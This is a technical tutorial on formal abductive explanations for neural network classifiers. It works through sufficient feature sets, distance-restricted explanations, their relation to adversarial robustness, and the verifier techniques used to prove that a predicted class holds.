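# Formal abductive explanations for neural network classifiers

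## What it means for part of an input to guarantee the predicted class

An abductive explanation of a classifier's decision is a minimal set of input features which, held at their observed values, guarantees the predicted class however the other features vary. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that approves a loan for an applicant with an income of 5,000, a job, a good loan history and an age of 30. The job and the good loan history explain the approval if the network approves everyone who has both, whatever their income and age, and if neither is enough without the other. The guarantee requires a proof that covers every possible applicant with a job and a good loan history, including applicants nobody has ever seen. It concerns only how the network behaves, not whether the loan is a good idea.

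Researchers call this line of work formal or logic-based explainability. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) dates it to 2018 and 2019 and says it arose because popular explanation tools lacked rigour.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one of a fixed set of classes. Each number in the list is a feature, such as the brightness of a pixel or one column of a table. A neural network computes the class in layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The activation function here is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its graph consists of two straight pieces, so the network is piecewise linear, and a solver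 that handles linear constraints can represent it exactly.

The last layer produces one raw score for each class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. Many networks then apply a softmax function, which converts logits into probabilities. Softmax never changes which class scores highest, so, as Queiroz and colleagues note, a proof about the predicted class can leave it out. The logit margin is the predicted class's logit minus another class's logit. The prediction stands as long as the margin over every other class is positive.

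The following network has three features, each between 0 and 1, and two classes, A and B:

logit A = x1 + ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1)

logit B = 0.5

Two hidden neurons are enough to build it. One computes ReLU(x1), which equals x1 because x1 is never negative. The other computes ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1), which is zero unless x2 + x3 exceeds 1. For the observed input (1, 1, 1), logit A is 1 + 1 = 2 and its margin over B is 1.5, so the network predicts A.

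### Sufficient sets, abductive explanations and smallest explanations

Write f(x) for the class that the network predicts on input x, D for the domain of all possible inputs, v for the observed input and c = f(v) for its class. A set S of features is sufficient when

for every x in D: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = c.

Fixing a feature means holding it at its observed value, and freeing it means letting it vary. Here the free features can take any value in the domain. The earliest formal work made the same choice, as Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, while later work often confines x to a bounded region around v.

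Marques-Silva calls a sufficient set a weak abductive explanation. He also gives a probabilistic version, in which the classifier must predict class c with probability 1 when the free features are drawn uniformly at random. The two versions agree when each feature has finitely many values, as he assumes. With continuous features they can differ, because a single input with a different predicted class has probability zero and so doesn't lower the probability of c below 1. The "for every" version is therefore preferable.

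An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. A smallest explanation is an abductive explanation with the fewest features. In the small network, logit B is always 0.5, so a set is sufficient exactly when logit A stays above 0.5 on every input that agrees with (1, 1, 1) on that set.

| Fixed features | Lowest value of logit A | Sufficient? | Abductive explanation? |
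|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no | no |
| {1} | 1 | yes | yes, and the smallest |
| {2} | 0 | no | no |
| {3} | 0 | no | no |
| {1, 2} | 1 | yes | no, feature 2 can go |
| {1, 3} | 1 | yes | no, feature 3 can go |
| {2, 3} | 1 | yes | yes |
| {1, 2, 3} | 2 | yes | no |

Fixing x1 at 1 makes logit A at least 1, since the ReLU term cannot be negative. Fixing x2 and x3 at 1 makes the ReLU term equal to 1, so logit A is at least 1 even when x1 is 0. Fixing x2 alone is not enough, because the input (0, 1, 0) agrees with the observed one on x2 but has logit A = 0 + ReLU(0) = 0, so the network predicts B. Such an input is called a counterexample. By symmetry, (0, 0, 1) is a counterexample for {3}. So {2, 3} is an abductive explanation, because neither feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. It is twice the size of {1}, but the definition compares a set only with its own subsets.

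Terminology for this distinction is inconsistent. Papers call a set "minimal" if removing any feature would break the guarantee, and "minimum" or "cardinality-minimal" if it is the smallest set that gives the guarantee. Wu and colleagues call their explanations "optimal" but note that they are only locally optimal, meaning minimal.

### Why one decision can have many explanations

Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because fixing more features can only shrink the set of inputs that must be classified as c. Let S be sufficient and let T be any set that contains S. Any input x that agrees with v on T also agrees with v on S, so f(x) = c by the sufficiency of S. Therefore T is sufficient.

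Any set of features that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient. Fixing every feature leaves only v itself, so the full set is always sufficient. Dropping features from it until no more can be removed without losing sufficiency gives an abductive explanation, so every decision has at least one. To test whether a sufficient set S is minimal, it is enough to try dropping each feature on its own. If a smaller subset T of S were sufficient, then removing a single feature outside T from S would leave a set that still contains T and is therefore sufficient. The search algorithms for neural networks rely on this.

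The endpoint can depend on the order in which features are freed. In the small network, freeing feature 1 first leads to {2, 3}, while freeing feature 2 first leads to {1}. The number of possible endpoints can grow very fast with the number of features. Take a classifier with twenty yes/no features that predicts A when at least ten of them are "yes", and an input where all twenty are. Fixing any ten features guarantees A, but fixing only nine does not, so every group of ten is an abductive explanation. There are 184,756 such groups, all of the same size, so asking for the smallest explanation does not narrow the choice.

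A single prediction by a trained model can also have many abductive explanations. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) reports an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, for which a decision tree's prediction has 482,185,073,664 abductive explanations, some of which use very different pixels. The paper also proves that there can be exponentially many smallest explanations, and concludes that deriving a single explanation is not informative enough.

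### From Boolean logic to neural networks

In Boolean logic, an implicant of a formula is a set of conditions that makes the formula true whatever values the other variables take. A prime implicant is one that stops being an implicant if any condition is removed. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) uses prime implicants to explain single decisions by classifiers that compute the probability of a class from the features and compare it with a threshold. It converts each classifier into a decision diagram, a graph of questions that ends in a yes or a no and always gives the same answer as the classifier, and extracts the prime implicants that match the given input.

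One example in the paper is a classifier that decides whether to admit students based on work experience, whether they are applying for the first time, the entrance exam and grades. A student with all four gets in, and the decision has three explanations: work experience with good grades; work experience with a first-time application and the exam; and a first-time application with the exam and good grades. On a real data set, a classifier that predicts a US congressman's party from 16 votes had 30 explanations for one Republican's record, and the two shortest each needed nine votes. The method's weak point is the conversion. The same paper proves that it is NP-hard even for naive Bayes classifiers, the simplest kind, so it cannot be expected to run quickly in every case.

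In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) renamed these explanations "sufficient reasons" and called a characteristic necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason for a decision. Their example is Greg, an applicant who passed the exam, has applied before, has poor grades and has work experience. One sufficient reason for his admission is that he passed the exam and has applied before, and the other is that he passed the exam and has work experience. Passing the exam is in both, so it is necessary, and changing it alone would flip the decision. In the small network, the sufficient reasons {1} and {2, 3} have no feature in common, so no feature is necessary. Changing any single feature of (1, 1, 1) leaves the prediction at A.

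Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, applied another method to neural networks, based on abduction, which gives abductive explanations their name. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. Here the prediction is the observation, the observed feature values are the hypotheses, and the network, written as a list of constraints, is the background theory. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of these feature values that, together with the constraints, entails the prediction. Such a set is again a prime implicant, and Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, treat "PI-explanation", "sufficient reason" and "abductive explanation" as names for the same notion. The method avoids converting the whole classifier in advance by using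 a solver on one input at a time.

The first networks studied were tiny, with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. On tables with 9 to 32 features, Ignatiev and colleagues found that the average abductive explanation kept between 28.5% and 86.7% of the features, depending on the data set, and for some inputs no feature could be removed. For networks trained to distinguish two digits in 784-pixel MNIST images, the average explanation kept about 64% of the pixels. An explanation with about 500 pixels is correct, but it is hard to see what a person would learn from it.

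They also trained four neural networks separately on the voting data. For the same congressman's record, these networks had abductive explanations of three to five votes, compared with nine for the Bayesian classifier. They suggest that neural networks may generalise better, but the result supports only the narrower conclusion that these networks depend on fewer votes around this record. A short explanation shows how little of the input a particular function needs, whether or not that function classifies congressmen correctly.

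### What LIME, SHAP and Anchors do instead

The best-known explanation tools are heuristic and treat the classifier as a black box. LIME makes altered copies of the input, records the predicted class for each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory to score each feature by its average effect on the output as features are fixed one after another. Both return a number for each feature, but neither returns a set of features that guarantees the predicted class.

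*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) comes closer to a guarantee. It describes its rules as local, "sufficient" conditions for a prediction, with the quotation marks in the original. As *MAnchors* (2025) restates the method, a rule's precision is the probability that a random input near the observed one gets the same class, given that it satisfies the rule. The method searches for a rule that covers as many inputs as possible and whose precision reaches a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ. Some inputs that satisfy such a rule may still get a different class. Shih and colleagues describe an anchor as a probabilistic extension of a prime implicant explanation, where the probability of getting the same class is always 1 for the prime implicant explanation.

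In the small network, if x2 is fixed at 1 and x1 and x3 are drawn uniformly from [0, 1], logit A is x1 + x3, which exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.875. A user who sets τ at 0.85 would therefore accept {2} as an anchor, even though it does not guarantee the class. A user who drew only ten samples would see no counterexample about one time in four.

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) uses exact methods to check how often this happens on real data for boosted trees, classifiers that add up the scores of many small decision trees. In one example, the classifier labels a pit viper a reptile, and Anchors returns the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad in the same data set also satisfies the rule, but the classifier labels it an amphibian. On one of the five data sets, 3.0% of Anchors rules were not sufficient,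 and on the other four the share was between 80.5% and 99.7%. For LIME, the share ranged from 24.0% to 94.1% across the five data sets.

This test may be unfair to anchors, which are only meant to have high precision, because it covers every combination of feature values, including ones that would never occur in practice. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) replies that the original definition of an anchor says changes to the other features "do not matter", and that a set with this property ought to pass the formal check. This is a good objection to the wording of the definition but a weaker one to the method, whose precision threshold explicitly allows exceptions.

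*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) repeated the check with binarized neural networks, whose weights take only two values, and showed more clearly how much the results depend on odd combinations of feature values. Counting every combination, 6.57% of Anchors explanations, 8.2% of LIME's and 58.89% of SHAP's met the formal condition. Ignoring counterexamples that broke rules extracted from the training data, such as "a husband is married", raised the shares to 70.1%, 47.88% and 95.0%. SHAP probably led partly because its explanations were longer, since a larger set is more likely to be sufficient, and most of the correct explanations from all three tools contained features that could be removed. The shares rose because the rules narrowed the domain D. Many of the inputs that were counterexamples to the heuristic explanations were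 ones like the unmarried husband, and an abductive explanation over the whole domain has to fix extra features to rule them out.

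## Why the guarantee covers a bounded region of inputs

A guarantee over the whole domain has to hold even for contradictory inputs, such as an unmarried husband. Most of the recent work on neural networks therefore limits the guarantee to inputs close to the observed one. Marques-Silva describes this as trading the global validity of an explanation for a local guarantee that existing tools can check.

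### Problems with an unlimited region

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example of a classifier with three real-valued features. It predicts class 1 when x1 lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x1 is at least x2 + x3, and class 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1) it predicts 1, and the only abductive explanation is the full set {1, 2, 3}, because any feature left free can flip the class by itself. Moving x1 to 2 does so, as does raising x2 or x3 above 3. If the changes to the three features can add up to at most 1, fixing x1 is enough to guarantee class 1, because 4x1 stays at 4 and x2 + x3 cannot exceed 3.

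In trained models, too, explanations grow when the region of allowed inputs grows. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) explained heart disease predictions by a neural additive model, which adds up the outputs of small networks that each read only a few features. When a continuous feature could move by at most a tenth of its standard deviation, the sets of features that guaranteed the prediction contained 29.1% of the 13 features on average. When it could take any value in the range seen in the training data, they contained 61.2%. A simpler search that frees one feature at a time gave 27.1% and 53.5% on the inputs it finished.

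Most inputs in an unbounded region also don't resemble anything in the data. If 300 pixels of a handwritten digit can take any brightness, nearly all the resulting images show the digit with noise in those pixels. A small region reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Solvers work better with bounds, too. To represent y = ReLU(z), a solver can use a binary variable a that records whether the neuron is on, with the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U·a and y ≤ z − L(1 − a). L and U are lower and upper bounds on z, which may not exist if the inputs are unbounded. Ignatiev and colleagues avoided the need for L and U by using constraints of the form "if the neuron is off, its output is at most 0", which modern solvers accept directly. Input bounds still help, though. In the small network, the second hidden neuron receives x2 + x3 − 1, which lies between −1 and 1 over all possible inputs, so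 the solver has to consider both the "on" and the "off" case. If no feature may fall by more than 0.4 from (1, 1, 1), this value lies between 0.2 and 1, so the neuron is always on and the whole network is linear over the region.

The last reason for bounding the region is scale. Even on the tiny networks of 2018, the better kind of solver took 53 seconds on average to explain one MNIST image, and the other kind found no explanation within an hour. In 2023 Huang and Marques-Silva put the limit at networks with a few tens of ReLU neurons. That limit may be out of date. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that a solver extracted all 3,755 formal explanations attempted for a set of trained ReLU networks, with every feature free to range over [0, 1]. The abductive explanations took 0.24 seconds on average but were still long, with a mean of 19.7 features and a median of 15.

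### Limiting the distance from the observed input

Huang and Marques-Silva add one condition to the definition of a sufficient set. With f, D, v and c as before, a set S of features is sufficient within distance ε when

for every x in D: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, and the distance from x to v is at most ε, then f(x) = c.

Huang and Marques-Silva call a minimal set of this kind a distance-restricted explanation, and *FAME* (2026) abbreviates it to ε-AXp. Adding features to a sufficient set still leaves it sufficient, because the earlier proof holds for any region of inputs.

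The definition needs a distance measure, usually an lp norm, and different norms can give very different regions for the same ε. The last column of this table shows when the small network predicts A throughout the region around (1, 1, 1), so that no feature has to be fixed.

| Distance | What it measures | No feature needs fixing when |
|---|---|---|
| l∞, or largest change | the biggest change to any one feature | ε < 0.5 |
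| l2, or Euclidean | the length of a straight line between the inputs | ε < 0.87 |
| l1, or total change | the sum of the changes to all features | ε < 1.5 |
| l0, or count | the number of features that change at all | ε < 2 |

The first three limits come from a single input, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where logit A falls to 0.5 and ties with logit B. No input at which A stops winning is closer under any of these three distances. Its largest change is 0.5, its Euclidean distance is about 0.87 and its total change is 1.5. The count distance limits how many features change but not by how much, so setting ε to the number of features gives back the unrestricted definition, as Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) point out in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*.

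Experiments on neural networks mostly measure distance by the largest change to any single feature, which makes the region a box. Each free feature can vary from vᵢ − ε to vᵢ + ε independently of the others, while a fixed feature stays at vᵢ. The box must also stay inside the domain, so a pixel already at full brightness can only get darker.

A box of this kind suits images, where every feature has the same unit. In tabular data, a change of 0.1 in age isn't comparable to a change of 0.1 in income, so Refaeli and colleagues first rescale continuous features to have the same spread. Yes/no features are harder to handle. If a loan classifier codes "has a job" as 0 or 1 and ε is 0.1, the applicant's job status stays the same throughout the region whether or not the explanation fixes it, so the explanation will leave it out even if the decision depends on it.

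Explanations can also limit the inputs by means other than distance. Izza and Marques-Silva distinguish reasoning over all inputs, inputs that satisfy explicit constraints (such as the rule that husbands are married), and inputs drawn from a probability distribution. Constraints can be combined with a distance limit. Using a distribution gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and they know of no clear way to build a distribution into an automated solver.

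### How the explanations change with ε

In the small network, under the largest-change distance, each free feature ranges from 1 − ε to 1. Logit A never falls when a feature rises, so it is lowest when every free feature is at 1 − ε. A set is sufficient when this lowest value is above 0.5. A tie counts as a failure because A is then no longer the only class with the highest logit.

| Fixed features | Lowest value of logit A | Sufficient when |
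|---|---|---|
| none | (1 − ε) + max(0, 1 − 2ε) | ε < 0.5 |
| {1} | 1 + max(0, 1 − 2ε) | always |
| {2} or {3} | 2 − 2ε | ε < 0.75 |
| {2, 3} | 2 − ε | always |

For ε below 0.5, the empty set is sufficient, so it is the only abductive explanation. From 0.5 to just below 0.75, the explanations are {1}, {2} and {3}. From 0.75 to 1, they are {1} and {2, 3}. At ε = 1 the region is the whole domain, so the unrestricted case has the same two explanations.

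A set that is sufficient for one ε is sufficient for every smaller one. If S is sufficient within ε and ε′ < ε, then any input within ε′ of v is also within ε of it, so the network predicts c for every such input that agrees with v on S. A set that is sufficient for one ε may not be sufficient for a larger one. For example, {2} is sufficient at ε = 0.6 but not at 0.8, where the input (0.2, 1, 0.2) agrees with the observed one on x2 and has logit A = 0.4.

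An abductive explanation may stop being minimal when ε shrinks. The set {2, 3} is an explanation at ε = 0.8. At ε = 0.6 it is still sufficient, but either feature can be dropped, so it is no longer an explanation. The smallest explanation can only stay the same size or get larger as ε grows, because the smallest explanation at a large radius is also sufficient at a smaller one. The number of explanations can rise or fall as ε grows. Huang and Marques-Silva write that it never falls, but in the small network it goes from one to three and then to two.

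### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example for an observed input v is an input within distance ε of v that the classifier assigns to a different class. The classifier is robust at v if there are none. Researchers have worked for more than a decade on finding adversarial examples and on proving that there are none, and they hold an annual competition for tools that do this for neural networks.

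A set S is sufficient within ε exactly when no adversarial example in the region agrees with v on S. This follows from the definition, which requires every input in the region that agrees with v on S to get class c. Any such input that gets another class is an adversarial example. The empty set is therefore sufficient exactly when the classifier is robust at v.

Any robustness tool can therefore test whether a set of features is sufficient if it lets the user fix some features, reports only genuine adversarial examples and never misses one that exists. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) expresses each test as a robustness query specified by the input, the features that may vary, ε and the network. Faster robustness tools also speed up the search for explanations.

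Adversarial examples also determine which features an explanation needs. If an adversarial example changes only features 1 and 3, every sufficient set must contain feature 1 or feature 3, because otherwise the example would match v on the whole set and still be classified differently. At ε = 0.8, one adversarial example for the small network, (0.2, 1, 0.2), changes only features 1 and 3, and another, (0.2, 0.2, 1), changes only features 1 and 2. None changes only features 2 and 3, and none changes a single feature. The minimal sets that contain a feature from each of {1, 3} and {1, 2} are {1} and {2, 3}, which are the two abductive explanations at that radius. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that this correspondence holds for any classifier and any ε.

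### A test on collision-avoidance networks

Huang and Marques-Silva tried the approach on the ACAS Xu networks, 45 publicly available neural networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network has five inputs describing the position and motion of two aircraft, and five classes of turning advice. It has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers, more than ten times as many neurons as the networks of 2018. For each network they picked three random points in the input space, 135 in all, and searched for an explanation at ε = 0.05 and at ε = 0.1. The verifier was Marabou, a program that turns a question about a network into a list of constraints and solves them. They allowed it 4,800 seconds for each check, and each explanation needed five checks, one per feature.

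| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of fixed features, out of five | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Inputs for which no feature needed fixing | 63 of 135 | 30 of 135 |
| Inputs with at least one check that ran out of time | 6 of 135 | 29 of 135 |

When a check timed out, the feature stayed fixed, so the resulting set is sufficient but may be larger than necessary. Computing one explanation took from under two seconds to nearly five hours, and most inputs took longer at the larger radius.

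For almost half the inputs, the explanation at 0.05 was the empty set. Huang and Marques-Silva describe such cases as having no explanation. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) treats the empty set as the only explanation, as the definition implies. Either way, the user learns that the network's advice is stable near this input, but not which of the five features mattered.

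Seven inputs had a larger explanation at radius 0.05 than at 0.1. This is possible because the search returns a minimal set, which may not be the smallest. At the smaller radius, the search can free a feature early that it had to keep at the larger one, and then have to keep several others instead. However, the results for the first point of the network N2_9 are inconsistent. The reported explanation is empty at 0.1, which means the network is robust within that radius around the point. It must then also be robust within 0.05, but the explanation reported there has two features. At least one of the two entries is therefore wrong, although neither search ran out of time.

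The experiment shows that formal explanations became possible for networks of a few hundred neurons once the region was small. These networks were fairly easy to explain in one respect, because the number of checks grows with the number of features and they have only five, while an image has hundreds or thousands.

### Boxes around words

A distance of 0.1 has no obvious meaning in text. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for networks that label film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. These networks represent each word as an embedding, a list of numbers (five, in these experiments) that places words with a similar effect on the label close together. La Malfa and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words that explains a prediction, and fixing a word in that set means fixing all five of its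 numbers.

"On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models" tries two kinds of region for the words outside the explanation. The first lets each number in a word's embedding change by up to ε. The second takes the k words whose embeddings are closest to the original word's and lets the embedding move anywhere in the smallest box that contains all of them.

Explanations grew quickly as the radius ε increased. For the ten-word review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest explanation at ε = 0.1 was the whole review. Between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, typical explanations grew from 5 words to 7.5, and the running time of the faster of the paper's two algorithms rose more than 300-fold. The paper used nearest-neighbour boxes for most of its results, because k was easier to interpret and tune than ε and the checks were faster. With k = 15, a reader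 can at least inspect the list of 15 similar words.

They then checked rules from Anchors. The rules had an average precision of 0.97 or more, but most failed the formal check:

| Network and data | Average precision | Sufficient within the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, film reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, tweets | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, film reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
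| Convolutional, tweets | 0.971 | 5.4% |

The method of La Malfa and colleagues can add the fewest words needed to make such a rule sufficient. The gap may be less serious than it looks, because almost every point in a box is a list of numbers that belongs to no word, so a rule can fail on an input that no text could produce. Some of the failures may be of this kind, but the percentages do not show how many.

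The regions also allow a test for bias. Suppose a person's name should not affect the label. If changing only the name within its box can change the label, then every sufficient set contains the name, because a set without it would allow that change. It is therefore enough to check whether such a change exists. For the input "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", with ε = 0.05, every sufficient set contained "Derrida". The result depends on the region, since a larger box around the name makes it easier to find a change that flips the label. The box may also contain points far from any other name.

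### Who chooses ε

The person who asks for the explanation chooses ε. Huang and Marques-Silva say the choice depends on how many inputs the explanation should cover, or on how robust the prediction needs to be. Neither criterion alone determines a value, and published experiments tend to use round values such as 0.05 and 0.1 without deriving them from the application.

Some applications offer better grounds for choosing ε. If an aircraft's sensor is accurate to within 2%, a region that matches this error covers every true value consistent with the reading. The explanation then shows which readings would have to be exact for the advice to be certain. A film review has no measurement error to guide the choice. A very small ε gives the empty set and a very large one can give the whole input, so a researcher could also pick an ε that gives explanations of a convenient length, and a reader would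 have trouble noticing.

No single value of ε suits every input either. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* includes a one-feature classifier whose prediction changes at about 0.6946. The input 0.7 keeps its class only for ε below about 0.0054, while the input 1.0 keeps it up to about 0.305. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that every classifier with real-valued features and more than one predicted class has inputs that are not robust, however small ε is, because the prediction has to change somewhere between two inputs with different classes. They conclude that trying to certify a whole model as robust is futile. Their argument doesn't rule out a guarantee for one given input and one stated ε, which is all that a distance-restricted explanation provides.

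A user could avoid choosing ε by finding the values at which the explanations change, which are 0.5 and 0.75 in the small network. On a large network, testing each value requires another search.

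## How a verifier proves that the predicted class keeps the highest logit

Any search for an abductive explanation tests many sets of features to see whether each is sufficient within ε. It runs each test with a verifier, a program that takes a network and a region of inputs and tries either to prove that a property holds for every input in the region or to find an input that violates it.

### From a set of features to a query

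Write g(x, k) for the logit that the network gives class k on input x. As before, v is the observed input, c is its class and S is the set of fixed features. The inputs to check form a box:

R(S) is the set of all x in D such that xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S and |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for every other i.

The verifier receives this box as one interval per feature, and the interval of a fixed feature has zero width. The claim to prove is that

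the minimum of g(x, c) − g(x, j), over all x in R(S) and all classes j ≠ c, is greater than 0.

The verifier only needs a positive lower bound on each margin, not this minimum itself. Suppose that for every rival class j it has a number bⱼ > 0 such that g(x, c) − g(x, j) ≥ bⱼ for all x in R(S). Then g(x, c) > g(x, j) for every rival j and every x in R(S). Class c therefore has the highest logit everywhere in the box, so the network always predicts c there and S is sufficient within ε.

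The reverse also holds if a tie counts as a failure. When S is sufficient, every margin is positive everywhere in the box. Because the network is continuous and the box includes its edges, each margin has a minimum in the box, and that minimum is positive. A verifier that could compute the exact minimum would therefore decide every test correctly.

A classifier with ten classes needs nine lower bounds on the margin, one for each rival class. The verifier can compute them separately, even by different methods, because the proof uses each bound independently. In the small network there is one rival, and its logit is always 0.5, so the lowest margin can be read from the earlier tables. Nobody can do that for a network with thousands of neurons, so verifiers compute bounds that are quick to compute but may be lower than the true minimum.

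### Interval propagation

The simplest method passes the intervals through the network one layer at a time. The lowest value of a weighted sum comes from using the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. The highest value of the sum comes from doing the reverse. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the interval with zero.

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) use an example network with three features, three hidden ReLU neurons, two classes and only positive weights. For the input (0, 1, 1), the logits are 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2, so the network predicts class 2. To test whether features 2 and 3 are sufficient, they fix both at 1 and let feature 1 vary over [0, 1].

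| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron 1 | 2×0 + 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 | 2×1 + 2×1 + 1×1 = 5 |
| Hidden neuron 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Hidden neuron 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Logit of class 1 | 2×3 + 1×3 + 1×6 = 15 | 2×5 + 1×5 + 1×7 = 22 |
| Logit of class 2 | 2×3 + 5×6 + 10 = 46 | 2×5 + 5×7 + 10 = 55 |

In the last row, the 2 is the sum of the weights on hidden neurons 1 and 2, which have the same range, and the 10 is the constant that the output neuron adds. The lowest possible logit for class 2 is 46 and the highest for class 1 is 22. The margin is at least 46 − 22 = 24, so features 2 and 3 are sufficient. This set is not minimal, because feature 3 is sufficient alone.

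The true margin never falls below 31. When feature 1 is 0, the logits for classes 1 and 2 are 15 and 46, and when it is 1, they are 22 and 55. Every hidden neuron stays on in between, so both logits change linearly and the margin rises from 31 to 33. Interval propagation gives a lower bound of 24 because it subtracts the highest class 1 logit, where feature 1 is 1, from the lowest class 2 logit, where feature 1 is 0, even though no single input produces both.

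### Bounding the margin directly

That mistake was harmless in the example, but it can make a proof fail. Suppose the predicted class has logit h + 1 and its rival has logit h, where h is the output of a hidden neuron and lies between 0 and 3. The predicted class always wins by exactly 1, but the interval for its logit is [1, 4] and the rival's is [0, 3]. Subtracting the rival's highest value from the predicted class's lowest gives a lower bound of 1 − 3 = −2 on the margin.

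The remedy is to subtract the rival's logit from the predicted logit before bounding. The margin is then (h + 1) − h = 1, which does not depend on h. Bounding the margin directly never gives a worse bound than bounding the two logits separately, because at every input the predicted logit is at least its own minimum and the rival's is at most its own maximum. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) add a last layer that outputs the margins, so the verifier only has to show that the network's outputs stay above zero.

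Subtracting the logits removes the problem only in the last layer. Two neurons in earlier layers may also depend on the same feature, and interval bounds treat them as if they could vary independently.

### Linear bounds through a ReLU

Methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly track shared dependence on the input features by bounding each margin with a linear function of them. Suppose a verifier has shown that a margin is at least w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b throughout the box. This function is lowest when each free feature with a positive coefficient is at the bottom of its interval and each one with a negative coefficient is at the top. A fixed feature contributes wᵢvᵢ. Because the bound has a separate term for each feature, its terms also give the amount by which each free feature can lower it, which *FAME* later uses to free many features at once.

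To obtain such a function, the verifier starts from the margin, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer, and replaces each ReLU with a linear function of its input. It then substitutes the formula for that input and repeats this layer by layer until only the features are left. Weighted sums are already linear, so the verifier only approximates the ReLUs that it can't tell will stay on or stay off.

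Let z be the input of a ReLU neuron and suppose it lies between L and U. If L ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and its output is exactly z. If U ≤ 0, it is always off and its output is exactly 0. If L is negative and U is positive, the neuron is undecided, and two straight lines enclose its output:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

The lower line is valid because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU graph, (L, 0) and (U, U), and the graph lies below it between them. The verifier substitutes the lower line for a neuron whose coefficient in the margin is positive and the upper line for one whose coefficient is negative.

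The choice of α can decide whether the proof succeeds. In the small network with feature 1 fixed and ε = 0.9, x1 = 1 while x2 and x3 lie between 0.1 and 1. The input of the undecided neuron, z = x2 + x3 − 1, therefore lies between −0.8 and 1. For this example only, the network also has a third class C with the logit x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5. The margin over B is 0.5 + ReLU(z), and the margin over C is x1 + ReLU(z) − (x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5) = ReLU(z) − z + 0.5. Both margins are at least 0.5 for every input in the box.

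| Method | Lower bound on margin over B | Lower bound on margin over C |
|---|---|---|
| Separate interval for each logit | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Linear bound with α = 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Linear bound with α = 1 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| True minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With α = 1, the margin over C is at least z − z + 0.5 = 0.5, because the undecided neuron cancels. Interval bounds miss this cancellation. For B, the same slope gives a lower bound of 0.5 + z, which falls to −0.3 when x2 and x3 are both 0.1. With α = 0, the proof works for B but fails for C. Linear bounds are usually tighter than intervals in deep networks, but a badly chosen slope can make them looser, as in the B column.

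A common rule is to choose the slope, 0 or 1, that leaves the smaller area between the two lines, which means α = 1 when U is greater than −L. Here U is 1 and −L is 0.8, so the rule gives α = 1, with which the verifier cannot prove the margin over B. Tuning the slopes for each margin works better. The verifier α,β-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *VNN-COMP 2026*, their report on the seventh verification competition. The proofs remain valid because the lower line is valid for every slope between 0 and 1.

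### Exact checking with constraints

A solver can also represent the undecided neurons exactly, using the previous section's four linear constraints for each ReLU, which include a binary variable for "on" or "off". The constraints for all the neurons, together with the interval for each feature, describe every input in the box and the logits that the network computes for it.

The solver then looks for an input that breaks the claim. Queiroz and colleagues write the claim as "the logit of c is greater than every other logit", so its negation is "some other logit is at least as high". Any values that satisfy both the network's constraints and this negation give a counterexample. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the set of features is sufficient.

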